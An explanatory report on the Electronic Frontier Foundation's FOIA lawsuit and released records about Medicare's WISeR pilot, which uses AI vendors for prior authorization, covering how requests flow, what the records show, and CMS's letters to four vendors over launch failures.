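# EFF's records on Medicare's AI prior authorization program

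## What is WISeR, and how does a request for care pass through it?

On 27 October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published more than 800 pages of government records about WISeR. WISeR is a Medicare pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. About 1,000 other pages had come out in September, and EFF obtained both batches by suing the government. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) uses the records to argue for stronger legal limits on automated decision-making by government, meaning the use of software to make, or substantially shape, decisions about people.

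### Medicare before the pilot

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with long-term disabilities. It covers 70 million people and cost nearly $1 trillion in 2025, about 14% of all federal spending, according to *Medicare Program Integrity*, a brief from the health policy research group KFF. Members can choose traditional Medicare (also called Original Medicare), in which the government pays doctors, hospitals and other providers, or Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the coverage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses regional private companies called Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs) to process traditional Medicare claims.

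Medicare Advantage insurers commonly require prior authorization, which means the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Traditional Medicare mostly has not required it. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, explains that contractors have long checked claims against coverage rules, before and after payment, but that doctors had to ask in advance for only a short list of things, such as implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides. According to CMS's *WISeR Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026), the agency had to waive parts of the Social Security Act that restrict its use of prior authorization for WISeR, using a power Congress gave it to test new ways to pay for care.

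WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model. CMS announced the pilot in summer 2025 and launched it on 1 January 2026. It runs to the end of 2031. Requests could be submitted from 5 January for treatment on or after 15 January.

### Why CMS wanted it

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so providers who do more earn more. CMS believes this often leads to unnecessary treatment and encourages fraud, and that other insurers have already used AI to reduce both. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS acknowledges that most providers put patients ahead of profit, but says some bill Medicare for expensive items for patients who may not benefit and who don't meet the coverage rules. Unnecessary procedures can also harm patients by causing pain, bleeding or infection. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports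 that Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, told an interviewer that the program's purpose "is not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors.

The agency looked for services that already had public coverage criteria, were typically elective, could endanger patients if misused, and cost enough or happened often enough to make a test worthwhile. It created no new coverage rules for them, so the companies apply existing national and local coverage determinations, the written policies on when Medicare pays for a given treatment. The program changed how often and how early someone checks whether care meets those policies.

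Much of the financial case for WISeR rests on skin substitutes, which are cellular or tissue materials that clinicians apply to wounds that won't heal, such as diabetic foot ulcers. Traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on the WISeR services in 2024, including $10.3 billion on skin substitutes, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The total was 5.3% of traditional Medicare's spending under Part B, the part that covers outpatient care. Average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. According to CBS News, the health department's inspector general warned that total spending on skin substitutes had climbed nearly 700% in two years and raised "major concerns about fraud, waste, and abuse."

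That is a strong reason to look hard at skin substitutes, but a much weaker one for everything else on the list, which came to about $2 billion nationwide. The pilot also doesn't cover skin substitutes in every state. As of March 2026, the companies in Arizona and Washington did not review them because the local coverage policy was no longer in force, so there was no rule to apply. KFF notes that CMS has also used separate rulemaking to change how it pays for skin substitutes. For epidural injections or bladder stimulators, then, the argument for WISeR has to rest more on protecting patients from poor care than on the headline dollar figure.

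### The states, the companies and the 13 services

CMS assigned one technology company to each state. CMS calls these companies model participants, while EFF and others call them vendors. They earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent.

| State | Vendor | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Noridian |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | Novitas |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | CGS |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Novitas |
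| Texas | Cohere Health | Novitas |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Noridian |

Thirteen services fall under review. Besides skin substitutes, they include:

- epidural steroid injections for pain;
- vertebral augmentation, in which a doctor injects cement into a fractured spinal bone;
- one form of cervical fusion, which joins bones in the neck;
- arthroscopic surgery on arthritic knees;
- implanted stimulators for five different targets: the spinal cord (chronic pain), the vagus nerve (epilepsy and, within approved trials, depression), the phrenic nerve (breathing), the sacral nerve (bladder control) and the hypoglossal nerve (sleep apnea);
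- devices to control urinary incontinence;
- penile implants;
- the deliberate destruction of part of the trigeminal nerve to stop severe facial pain.

CMS had planned to include deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for spinal stenosis as well, but postponed both.

The pilot applies in hospital outpatient departments, ambulatory surgery centers, doctors' offices and patients' homes. CMS left out emergency care, inpatient-only services and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. The pilot also excludes members of Medicare Advantage and Railroad Medicare, and claims from the Veterans Affairs and Indian Health systems. CGS Medicare, the Ohio contractor, tells doctors in its *WISeR Model Q&As* that epidural steroid injections need authorization but radiofrequency ablation and sacroiliac joint injections, two other common pain procedures, do not.

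### One injection, three routes

CBS News tells the story of Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. Every quarter for several years, he had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for an epidural steroid injection, which puts anti-inflammatory medicine into the space around the spinal nerves. On a trip in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval first. He went back about a month later for the injection, and his clinic then wanted him to come in a third time, "just to fill out a piece of paper" about how he felt.

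CMS's paperwork for epidurals probably explains that third trip. In the March 2026 version of its guide, CMS requires a history, examination and imaging that point to a qualifying cause, such as a herniated disc pressing on a nerve. The pain must have lasted at least four weeks, unless it comes from acute shingles. Four weeks of gentler treatment must also have failed, unless the patient couldn't tolerate it. The doctor has to score pain or function before treatment and use the same scale at every follow-up. A patient can have at most four sessions per region of the spine in twelve months, and a repeat session requires proof of at least 50% improvement lasting at least three months. Under a literal reading, a patient whose relief fades after ten weeks would not qualify for a repeat session, although CMS allows a second attempt with a different technique if the first injection underperforms.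 CMS has since revised the epidural requirements in version 6.0, according to the American College of Radiology's notice *Peripheral Nerve Coverage Policies*.

Once the file is ready, an Oklahoma clinic can send its request directly to Humata Health by web portal, fax or mail. The vendor first checks basic details and dismisses the request without considering the medical question if, for example, the Medicare number is invalid. The clinic then has to correct the error and start again. Otherwise, the vendor uses its software and clinicians to compare the records with the coverage policy. It has three calendar days to answer (the 72-hour rule). The limit drops to two days if the vendor agrees that waiting could seriously jeopardize the patient's life, health or recovery of function, which CMS expects to be rare. CMS writes in its guides that vendors "typically" answer within the ordinary three-day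 limit, but in its published answers it promises corrective action against those that don't.

If the vendor finds that the request meets Medicare's rules, it issues an affirmation, which is valid for 120 days. A patient who needs injections all year will need more than one. An affirmation makes payment likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the MAC can still deny a claim over a technical fault or new information.

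The clinic also needs a tracking number, which must appear on the claim. Only Medicare's claims system can generate it. The vendor sends the details to the MAC, the MAC requests the number, and because the system works in batches this can take 24 to 36 hours, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The MAC then passes the number to the vendor, which passes it to the clinic. Sometimes the decision arrives before the number, and the clinic has to hold its claim or, after a denial, wait for the number before trying again, even if the vendor met its 72-hour deadline.

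The clinic can instead send its request to Novitas, the MAC it already deals with. Novitas should forward it to Humata within one calendar day, "or as soon as practicable." CMS warns that this route may take longer, because the 72 hours cover only the vendor's part of the work.

The clinic can also skip the request, give the injection and submit the bill. The MAC then suspends the claim and sends it to the vendor for pre-payment review, which takes place after treatment but before payment. The vendor asks for the medical records, and the clinic has 45 days to supply them. If the clinic misses that deadline, the MAC denies the claim. Once the vendor has all the records, it has three days to recommend paying or refusing the claim, and the MAC acts on the recommendation. If the claim is refused, Medicare will not pay related bills either, such as the facility's charge or the anesthesia.

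### When the answer is no

A denial, officially a "non-affirmation," comes as a letter to the provider with a copy to the patient. CMS requires vendors to explain the decision in detail and say what the provider can do next. Until April 2026, one failed item led to denial of the whole request. Vendors can now approve part of a request and deny the rest.

The usual next step is to resubmit with better paperwork. Providers can resubmit as often as they like, using the original tracking number, and each attempt starts a new three-day review period. When resubmitting, the doctor can also ask for a call with one of the vendor's clinicians, which CMS calls peer-to-peer review. The clinician must have expertise in the condition, and the vendor must try to fit the doctor's schedule. The vendor must give a decision by the end of the call, or within 24 hours if something prevents that.

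Appealing is harder. Medicare's appeals system handles claims for payment, and a denied request is not yet a claim. To appeal, the provider must first treat the patient, submit a bill that the MAC is certain to refuse, and then contest the refusal. Before treatment, the provider should give the patient a formal notice that Medicare will probably not pay and that the patient may owe the money. CMS correctly states that WISeR preserves all existing appeal rights, but someone has to risk the cost of treatment before using them. A patient who can't afford that risk is left with resubmission.

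### Is it optional?

CMS calls prior authorization under WISeR voluntary because no provider has to ask for it. The label has drawn both practical and legal criticism. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports one critic's alarm that CMS used the label to get around statutory limits on prior authorization.

Critics of the program respond that a clinic takes a risk if it skips the request. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article hostile to the pilot in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, points out that the same vendor can reject the claim after treatment and leave the patient with the bill. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu reports that doctors in Washington describe seeking approval for procedures they could previously schedule immediately.

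On the design alone, the critics have the stronger argument. A provider can choose when the vendor reviews a case but can't decline the review. The only real way to avoid review is an exemption for providers with a good record, which lasts at least a year and still allows up to ten spot checks annually. CMS requires ten requests and a 90% affirmation rate but lets vendors lower the percentage; Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* page gives 80% for Washington. Only prior authorization requests count, so a clinic that always treats first and bills later can never qualify.

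Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University found that use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with the rest of the country, and epidural injections by about 15% between January and June, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The researchers could not tell how much of the lost care was wasteful and how much legitimate.

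### Who makes the decision

A CMS rule requires a licensed clinician to decide every recommendation not to pay, whether for an advance request or a bill under pre-payment review. The rule appears on CMS's website and is quoted in Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Software can approve a request without a clinician, and CMS wants these "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

CMS's instructions to vendors are a little looser than the public rule. They require a clinician to conduct a medical review and "confirm" that a request fails the coverage criteria before the vendor issues a denial. Software may therefore have flagged the case already, and Financial Express notes that the clinician may rely on the software's assessment. CMS responds that it audits vendors' decisions, cuts the pay of vendors that make wrong ones, and can expel a vendor whose error rate is high.

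## How did EFF obtain the records, and what is in them?

EFF is a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology. It regularly asks federal agencies for documents and posts what it gets. It obtained the WISeR records through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency doesn't respond in time.

### How FOIA works

A requester describes the records it wants and doesn't have to say why. The agency then has 20 working days to answer, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. A requester with an urgent need can ask for expedited processing, which moves the request up the queue. The agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether to grant it. Agencies often miss these deadlines.

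The law has nine exemptions that let an agency withhold a whole document or black out passages, but the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information matters a lot for WISeR because private companies wrote much of what EFF wanted. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, an agency using this exemption has not had to prove that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

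If the agency misses the deadline to respond, the requester can go straight to federal court. A judge can order the agency to release the records, and the agency must justify anything it withholds.

### From the request to the lawsuit

EFF requested the records on 29 January 2026, four weeks after the pilot began. CMS had declined to publish the contracts or the companies' applications despite several requests from Congress, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

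EFF's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) has 14 items, including the vendors' contracts and applications, audit reports, software manuals and tests of the AI. The last two items cover whatever CMS had already given to two earlier requesters, the company Performant Healthcare Solutions and the law firm Wharton Law. Asking for those records made sense because CMS would already have searched for them.

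EFF also asked CMS to waive its fees and expedite the request. To show urgency, it cited a Senate investigation that found AI systems denying care up to 16 times more often than usual, and a survey in which 94% of physicians said prior authorization leads to poor outcomes for patients. The Senate investigation looked at Medicare Advantage insurers, and neither source was about WISeR, which had barely started.

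CMS acknowledged the request on 14 February, after the 10-day deadline had passed. Even counting from that acknowledgement, the 20 working days ran out in mid-March. On 24 March, CMS's online portal still listed the expected response date as "Undetermined."

EFF sued the next day in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case number 3:26-cv-02591). EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) makes a single legal claim, that CMS wrongfully withheld the records by missing the deadline. EFF asked the judge to order CMS to process and release all the records, waive the fees and pay EFF's legal costs.

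The complaint also describes early reports of delays and high denial rates, but only to explain why the public needed the documents. EFF sued for access to records and did not ask the court to stop WISeR or decide whether the pilot is legal. CMS has since released records, but that does not show whether a judge would find fault with the program.

### The two releases

EFF published the first batch of records in September and the second on 27 October. Some coverage gives a total of about 1,800 pages, which combines the two releases. TechTarget used that figure as if EFF had received all the pages within about a week.

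CMS seems to be sending the documents in batches. The main September file in EFF's document list has "2nd interim release" in its name, and EFF wrote in a post that month that CMS "continues to produce records." Neither that post nor EFF's case page mentions a court order or a timetable for the rest. The case page lists no release after October, and *Medicare's AI Experiment* (Hongo, 2026), EFF's newsletter post of 11 November, still directed readers to EFF's October article.

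October's two files total 843 pages, according to the page ranges on EFF's case page. Of these, 613 are applications from 66 companies that wanted to become vendors, 60 of which were unsuccessful. Another 164 pages are contracts with outside firms. The remaining 66 pages, which drew the most attention, are CMS's letters to vendors and the vendors' replies. The largest part of September's main file is 314 pages of status emails from the MACs, the contractors that process Medicare claims.

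EFF had taken a position on WISeR before it saw any of the records, and it chooses which pages to highlight in its articles. But it has put the files online, so anyone can check its interpretation against them.

### What each kind of record can prove

Some of the documents predate the launch. The Innovation Center Investment Plan, a 38-page internal document from June 2025, sets out CMS's evidence for the pilot, its strategy, its legal basis and how it might expand. CMS's Office of the Actuary, which forecasts Medicare's costs, provided eight pages of estimates of the pilot's potential impact. These papers are good evidence of what CMS hoped for and what its staff had warned it about, but weak evidence of what happened later, or even of what CMS intends now. According to EFF, the investment plan "considers the possibility" of adding more urgent services such as air ambulances, cancer treatment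 and MRI scans. That wording is safer than HEALTH CARE un-covered's later statement that CMS "reportedly plans" to include much the same services.

Other documents set out the program's rules. The participation agreements, which are the contracts between CMS and the six vendors, cover the vendors' duties and pay, CMS's oversight, and when CMS can step in. A Reviewer Guidebook lists the criteria for choosing vendors. A Data Reporting Guide explains how CMS audits vendors and calculates their quality scores, the ratings for speed and accuracy that affect what they earn. These are the most reliable records for questions such as how a vendor gets paid, because the contracts set those terms, but they don't show whether CMS enforced them.

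The MACs' status emails are the best source in either release on what happened after the launch. The MACs wrote them for CMS while the problems were going on, and included counts of requests, vendors' response times and lists of technical faults. But the tallies that EFF has highlighted each cover only two vendors, so they don't show results for all six states. The MACs also forward requests and pass on the tracking numbers that clinics need for their claims, so they were not neutral observers and may have contributed to some of the delays.

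The September release also includes spreadsheets that, judging by their titles, contain data on request volumes and submission statuses. EFF includes them in its document list but not in the inventory on its case page. They may be more useful than the emails to anyone who wants to recalculate the figures.

Five more spreadsheets contain medical providers' responses to a feedback form about one vendor, Innovaccer in Ohio. EFF dates the responses to March 2026. In them, doctors and their staff describe how delays affected patients, which data on response times doesn't show. But people with a complaint are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so we can't use the responses to estimate how common such cases were.

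CMS sent letters to four of the six vendors. In some it asked for information, and in others it demanded a corrective action plan, which is a written plan for fixing failures. The letters prove what CMS knew and when, and the vendors give their side in their replies. But the letters are allegations, and the absence of letters to the other two vendors doesn't prove that they performed well.

The applications need the most caution. Each company wrote its application to win a contract, so it shows what the company promised CMS about its software and staff, but not how either has worked since. The contracts with outside firms show that CMS hired others to help run, monitor and evaluate the pilot, but they contain no evaluation findings.

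Nearly all the evidence about performance comes from the first months of 2026. Hanson dates CMS's letters to between January and March, and the latest status report cited in EFF's September article is from 6 April. Muoio (2026), in *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot*, also describes September's pages as covering the program's opening months. The records are therefore strong evidence about the launch of a pilot due to run for six years, but they don't show whether the vendors have improved since the spring, or whether later rule changes, such as letting vendors approve part of a request, made a difference.

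### What EFF asked for and has not published

The table compares the 14 items in the request with the documents that EFF lists.

| EFF's request | What EFF has published |
|---|---|
| 1. The Innovation Center's plan for WISeR | September: the investment plan |
| 2. Agreements with all six vendors | September |
| 3. How vendors are paid | September: in the agreements and the Data Reporting Guide |
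| 4. All applications | October: 66 companies |
| 5. Agreements on sharing patient data | September: business associate agreements, the privacy contracts that health law requires |
| 6. How CMS vetted and chose vendors | September: the Reviewer Guidebook, but no completed assessments listed |
| 7. Tests of the vendors' technology | None listed |
| 8. Contracts with outside firms | October |
| 9. Audits, monitoring and evaluation | Partial: status emails, spreadsheets, provider feedback and letters, but no finished audit or evaluation listed |
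| 10. User manuals and training materials | None listed |
| 11. CMS's instructions on data and on communicating with providers | None listed separately |
| 12. How quality scores work | September: the Data Reporting Guide |
| 13–14. Documents CMS gave to two earlier requesters | None listed |

The most important gap is item 7, in which EFF asked for any tests of accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations in the vendors' systems. A biased system would treat some groups of patients worse than others. Explainability means whether a person can find out why the software reached its result. A hallucination is something the software makes up, such as a detail that isn't in the patient's file. Without such tests, outsiders have no good way to know how often the software gets a case wrong.

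It is unknown why the tests are missing. CMS may have withheld them as confidential business information, or it may not have processed them yet. It may also have none, either because the vendors tested their own products and kept the results or because nobody ran the tests. FOIA doesn't require an agency to create records it doesn't hold. If EFF and CMS litigate over the missing records, CMS will have to describe its search and defend what it withheld, which should rule out some of these explanations.

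Relevant information may already be public in the 48 pages of September's main file that the case page doesn't describe. But when EFF released that file, it wrote that important questions about the AI systems remained open, and it probably wouldn't have overlooked the information it had sued for.

CMS planned some checks of its own. EFF's request quotes a January statement from CMS about testing the vendors' online portals while monitoring whether they answered within 72 hours, which is a check on speed. CMS also measures the accuracy of vendors' decisions for the quality scores, but a clinician is supposed to review each denial before it reaches CMS. An audit of final decisions therefore can't show how often the software was wrong before that review, or how often the clinician caught the mistake. The results of these audits are also missing from EFF's inventory, and Healthcare Dive reports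 that lawmakers have asked CMS when it will release them.

The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes EFF's charge that CMS handed decisions to private companies "without sufficient transparency, testing, or legal limits." The best support in the records for the charge about testing is a warning from Innovaccer, which told CMS about a month before the launch that it would go live with software it had not fully tested. The warning came from only one vendor and concerned unfinished features rather than wrong or biased answers. For the other five vendors, the missing tests are a good reason to demand disclosure, but they don't prove that the testing was inadequate.

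## What did Medicare's letters to four vendors say about the launch?

CMS announced WISeR in late June 2025 and started it six months later, but the vendors had much less time to prepare. CMS took applications from 27 June to 25 July, according to the law firm Benesch's alert *CMS Launches WISeR Model* (2025). WEDI (2025), an industry group for the exchange of health data, listed the six winners on 10 November, eight weeks before the first requests could come in. CMS may have told the companies earlier, but Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, described "an aggressive rollout" to KFF Health News, whose article CBS News also published.

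To open on time, a vendor needed a working portal, a data link to its MAC, clinicians to review requests, a way to send decision letters, and people to answer the phone. A software engineer at one of the companies, who spoke to Think Global Health anonymously for fear of retaliation, called six months "a stupidly short timeline" and blamed it for the glitches that followed. Todd Baker, a former head of the Ohio State Medical Association, told KFF Health News that the pace was "quicker than normal" for the federal government. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center in charge of the pilot, did not comment on the schedule but said the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care."

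EFF accused CMS in an October post of ignoring providers' calls for a delay, according to The Dispute Index. "Ignoring" is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Before the launch, one vendor referred in writing to CMS's decision not to delay, so the agency had at least made a choice. CMS also postponed two of the planned services, but kept the January date for the rest.

### Innovaccer's plan to approve everything

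Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, was the vendor that mentioned CMS's decision. About a month before the launch, it warned CMS that its software would be incomplete and not fully tested. According to EFF, the company said that the requirements and expectations kept changing, that it was unclear how the project was governed, and that there was no time for end-to-end testing with doctors' offices. In such testing, trial requests go from the clinic to the decision and back.

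Innovaccer said it would "auto-affirm" every prior authorization request until the software was ready. Auto-affirming means approving requests without checking whether they meet Medicare's rules. Because CMS would not move the start date, the company wrote, "auto-affirming is the only path available."

Innovaccer's plan to approve requests it couldn't check was probably the least harmful option for patients, because treatment can't go ahead if a request is refused or left waiting. The plan also went against the company's financial interest, since vendors earn money from requests that don't end in a paid claim. That makes its warning more believable. Innovaccer may have hoped for a delay, but it had little else to gain by exaggerating its problems.

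For CMS, the plan defeated the purpose of the pilot in Ohio. Doctors would have to do the paperwork, but nobody would screen out waste. A clinic asking for a useless skin substitute would get the same affirmation as a clinic with a good case. The plan would also make the early results from Ohio hard to interpret. If doctors there performed fewer of the targeted procedures while Innovaccer was approving everything, the cause would have to be the hassle of asking or the fear of a refusal.

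It isn't clear whether Innovaccer followed the plan, or for how long. In slides for Ohio doctors dated 11 August (Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program*, 2026), the company lists both affirmations and denials as starting in its first phase, so the automatic approvals may have been brief. By August it was approving about 80% of cases.

Complaints from Ohio also suggest that not every request went through quickly. In March, one practice reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. An executive at the Ohio Urology Group estimated that requests took two weeks, according to a Washington Post investigation that HEALTH CARE un-covered summarized in May. Innovaccer may have dropped its plan for automatic approvals by then. But even automatic approvals could easily have been delayed, because someone still had to receive each request, match it to a patient, send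 the details to the MAC and pass the tracking number back to the clinic. Innovaccer had warned CMS that it lacked time to test that whole process with providers.

### Ohio: a portal that missed two deadlines

Innovaccer's online portal was due to open on 5 January, but CMS extended the deadline to 5 February. On 20 February, CMS sent the company a performance notice because the portal "was still not operational" by the new deadline. Hanson reports that CMS demanded a corrective action plan and warned that it would withhold payments if Innovaccer missed the plan's deadlines. This letter had the harshest language of the four he describes.

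The threat may have been weaker than it sounds. If Innovaccer was still approving every request in February, it was earning little or nothing from prior authorization, so CMS had little to withhold for those weeks. The company still had future earnings to lose.

The October release has no written reply from Innovaccer, but in the August slides the company says it started two months later than the other vendors. It doesn't explain whether it means joining the pilot or handling requests, and the same slides give 5 January as its go-live date. It launched the portal in the first half of 2026 and set up its call center for doctors' offices in the same phase, after the pilot had begun. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's May article, the portal had not worked "until recently." Together with CMS's notice, that puts the portal's opening between late February and May, at least six weeks late.

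Parts of Innovaccer's system were still incomplete after the portal opened, according to a status report of 6 April. In August, the company was getting 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails every weekday, 70% of them from people asking what had happened to a request. It was still improving the status updates in its portal. It had also stopped accepting medical records by post, because much of its own mail came back and it couldn't keep track of the records that clinics sent. The total workload was "substantially more volume than we projected," according to the slides.

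Innovaccer fixed the fault that CMS wrote about, but the volume of calls suggests that many clinics still couldn't easily check the status of their requests.

### New Jersey: 459 cases without a letter

On 6 February, two weeks before its notice to Innovaccer, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that "459 cases are awaiting a decision letter" and that some were 23 days old, against a limit of three. The oldest cases must have dated from about 14 January, the day before the first treatments the pilot covered, so the backlog began almost immediately.

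CMS's wording doesn't make clear what had gone wrong. Genzeon's reviewers might not have reached a decision in those 459 cases, which would suggest a shortage of reviewers or slow software. Or they might have decided but failed to send the letters, which would suggest a mailing problem. The number is also hard to judge without knowing how many requests Genzeon had received by then.

Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes. There is little later evidence to test that. Dorota Gribbin, a New Jersey rehabilitation doctor, told KFF Health News that one patient had already gone to the hospital for more expensive care by the time a back procedure was approved. The June article doesn't date the case, which could have happened before Genzeon's fixes.

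### Arizona: decisions that nobody received

On 27 February, CMS wrote to Zyter, the Arizona vendor, after learning that "no prior authorization determination letters had been sent" to providers or patients. If that had been true since requests opened on 5 January, the problem had lasted more than seven weeks. CMS added that Zyter "may lack adequate processes" for handling providers' complaints, which may partly explain why the problem lasted so long.

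Zyter answered that it had joined the pilot about a month after the other vendors, on a "compressed onboarding timeline." It described the problems as technical and said they "did not affect the clinical review process." It said its workflows met the program's deadlines as of 28 February, the day after CMS's letter.

Zyter may be right about clinical review in a narrow sense, since its clinicians could have judged every file properly while the system for sending letters was broken. But without a denial letter, a practice can't easily correct its paperwork and may not know there is a denial to discuss with the vendor's clinician. Unless practices could get the same information from the portal or by phone, the missing letters would have delayed care as much as a slow review.

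The repair date is also odd. If Zyter fixed the fault in a day, a trial run before the launch would probably have caught it. More likely, the company was already working on it when CMS wrote.

Doctors in Arizona later reported other problems. In an April webinar, a Zyter executive acknowledged a large payment backlog dating back to January. Jerry Sobel, a pain specialist near Phoenix, told KFF Health News that as of May, Medicare still hadn't paid him for nine epidurals. Sutton said the payment backlogs "are currently being resolved." The MAC also handles those claims, so Zyter may not have caused all of the backlog. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported in May that Arizona doctors were spending more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a peer-to-peer call about a denial, then waiting weeks for the call. Sundar Subramanian, Zyter's chief executive, said the company continuously monitors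 its operations and works with the people affected to improve providers' experience.

Zyter may still have been meeting its deadlines by the end of February, as it claimed. The deadlines cover decisions on requests, so a vendor can meet them while doctors still wait for a phone call or a payment.

### Washington: blank letters and questionable denials

CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the Washington vendor, on 17 March after receiving complaints from providers. It cited blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the program's guidance.

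The remark about denials is potentially the most serious criticism in the four letters, because CMS was questioning whether Virtix was applying the rules correctly. CMS had not yet concluded that Virtix was denying requests it should have approved. Its other complaints were about late decisions, missing letters and a broken portal.

Clinics may have called some letters incomplete only because they were approvals sent without a tracking number. Virtix Health says in *WISeR in Practice*, a set of answers to providers, that CMS advised vendors to share their decisions even before a number was available. Virtix adds the number once Noridian, the MAC for Washington, has issued it. This wouldn't explain a blank letter or the pattern of denials.

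Virtix's portal also showed updates and documents about a request only to the employee who had submitted it, according to an April report from the office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. When that employee was out, no one else at the clinic could check on the patient's case. Cantwell opposes the pilot, but any clinic using the portal could confirm or deny this claim.

The October release has no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer. Virtix did explain the delays to the Seattle Times in March, in an article that The Spokesman-Review also carried. The company acknowledged that it responded slowly in the first weeks and that this affected patients, blamed an unexpectedly high number of requests, and said it was investing in improvements.

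### Two corrective action plans

CMS demanded Corrective Action Plans from two vendors, Virtix and Innovaccer, about four months apart. EFF's September post describes Virtix as "the vendor that CMS required to submit a Corrective Action Plan." Hanson, writing about the letters released in October, reports the demand to Innovaccer.

CMS's demand for a plan from Innovaccer came in the notice of 20 February and concerned the portal. Its demand to Virtix became public in June, when Suzan DelBene, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington, announced it at an event with patients and doctors. She also released a letter to CMS there, dated 22 June. Her press release, on the site Capitol Releases, says that CMS ordered the plan for "noncompliance" with the 72-hour rule. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm alert, also attributes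 the order to missed 72-hour deadlines, both for prior authorization and for pre-payment review. The letters in the October release stop in March, so they don't include the order to Virtix.

When EFF wrote its September post, only Virtix's plan had been in the news. The October records added Innovaccer's. They also show that CMS had been raising failures with vendors since at least 6 February, before its order to Virtix. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* mistakenly called that order the agency's first acknowledgment of WISeR's failures, though it may have been the first that the public heard of.

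The June order shows that Virtix's delays lasted beyond the first few weeks, or at least that CMS was not satisfied with how the company had dealt with them. Doctors at the University of Washington were still describing long waits and "blanket denials" that month, Fu reports. It is unclear whether Virtix has consistently met the deadline since then.

CMS also chose Washington as the first state for its exemptions from review. It planned to start them on 6 July, according to The National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). Exemptions could have cut Virtix's workload and spared many clinics the paperwork. But whether a clinic qualified depended on Virtix's approvals, and CMS had questioned the company's denials in March. If Virtix had wrongly denied a clinic's requests, the clinic could have missed out on an exemption as a result.

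### Was this good oversight or a premature launch?

Hanson writes that the letters show regulators "doing what oversight is meant to do," and there is a fair case for that. Before the launch, CMS told KUOW, a Seattle radio station, that it would penalize vendors for slow responses and inappropriate denials. In its published answers, CMS said the 72-hour limit would apply from 5 January even though it was still testing the portals with vendors and providers. The letter to Genzeon went out about a month after that date. CMS identified specific failures, demanded fixes, and threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer. The release includes replies from two vendors, and both reported fixing most or all of the problems CMS raised. A pilot is also a reasonable place to discover faults, since its purpose is to test something before it is used everywhere.

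CMS appears to have acted more slowly in Washington. The 72-hour rule had applied since January and Virtix publicly admitted to delays in March, but the order for a corrective action plan became public only in June. CMS may have pressed the company privately in between, but patients who needed injections for pain were still waiting during that time.

The case that CMS started too early is strongest in Ohio. Innovaccer told CMS in advance that the software wouldn't be ready, and CMS went ahead. Good oversight afterwards can't excuse that, because CMS didn't need a pilot to discover a problem the vendor had already described. The next clearest example is Arizona, where Zyter joined late and CMS could have given it a later start date.

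The timetable's share of the blame is harder to judge in New Jersey and Washington. Virtix blamed the volume of requests, and Innovaccer also had more work than it expected. Extra months of preparation wouldn't necessarily have corrected a bad forecast. Starting with one state or a few services would have helped more, because a vendor could have seen how many requests came in before taking on all 13 services. CMS pays the claims for these treatments, so it should have been able to give the companies a reasonable estimate.

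The timetable also can't explain why only some vendors got letters. Humata Health in Oklahoma and Cohere Health in Texas faced the same January launch, but none of the CMS letters in the release went to them. Experience may have helped, since both companies already handle prior authorization for Medicare Advantage plans. But Think Global Health reports that four of the six vendors do that work, so at least two of the companies that received letters had similar experience. HEALTH CARE un-covered claims that all six vendors failed to meet CMS's standards. The letters support that claim for at most four vendors, and in them CMS only asks a question about Virtix's denials.

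CMS could have supervised the vendors well once WISeR began and still have been wrong not to postpone it. For Ohio, at least, postponement looks like the better choice. A few more months of testing would also have cost Medicare less than the headline figures suggest. Skin substitutes accounted for most of the spending that the pilot targeted, and on the day WISeR began, CMS separately introduced a flat rate for them of $127.14 per square centimeter. Think Global Health reports that the new rate is expected to cut spending on them by 90%, so most of the savings on skin substitutes would have come without WISeR.

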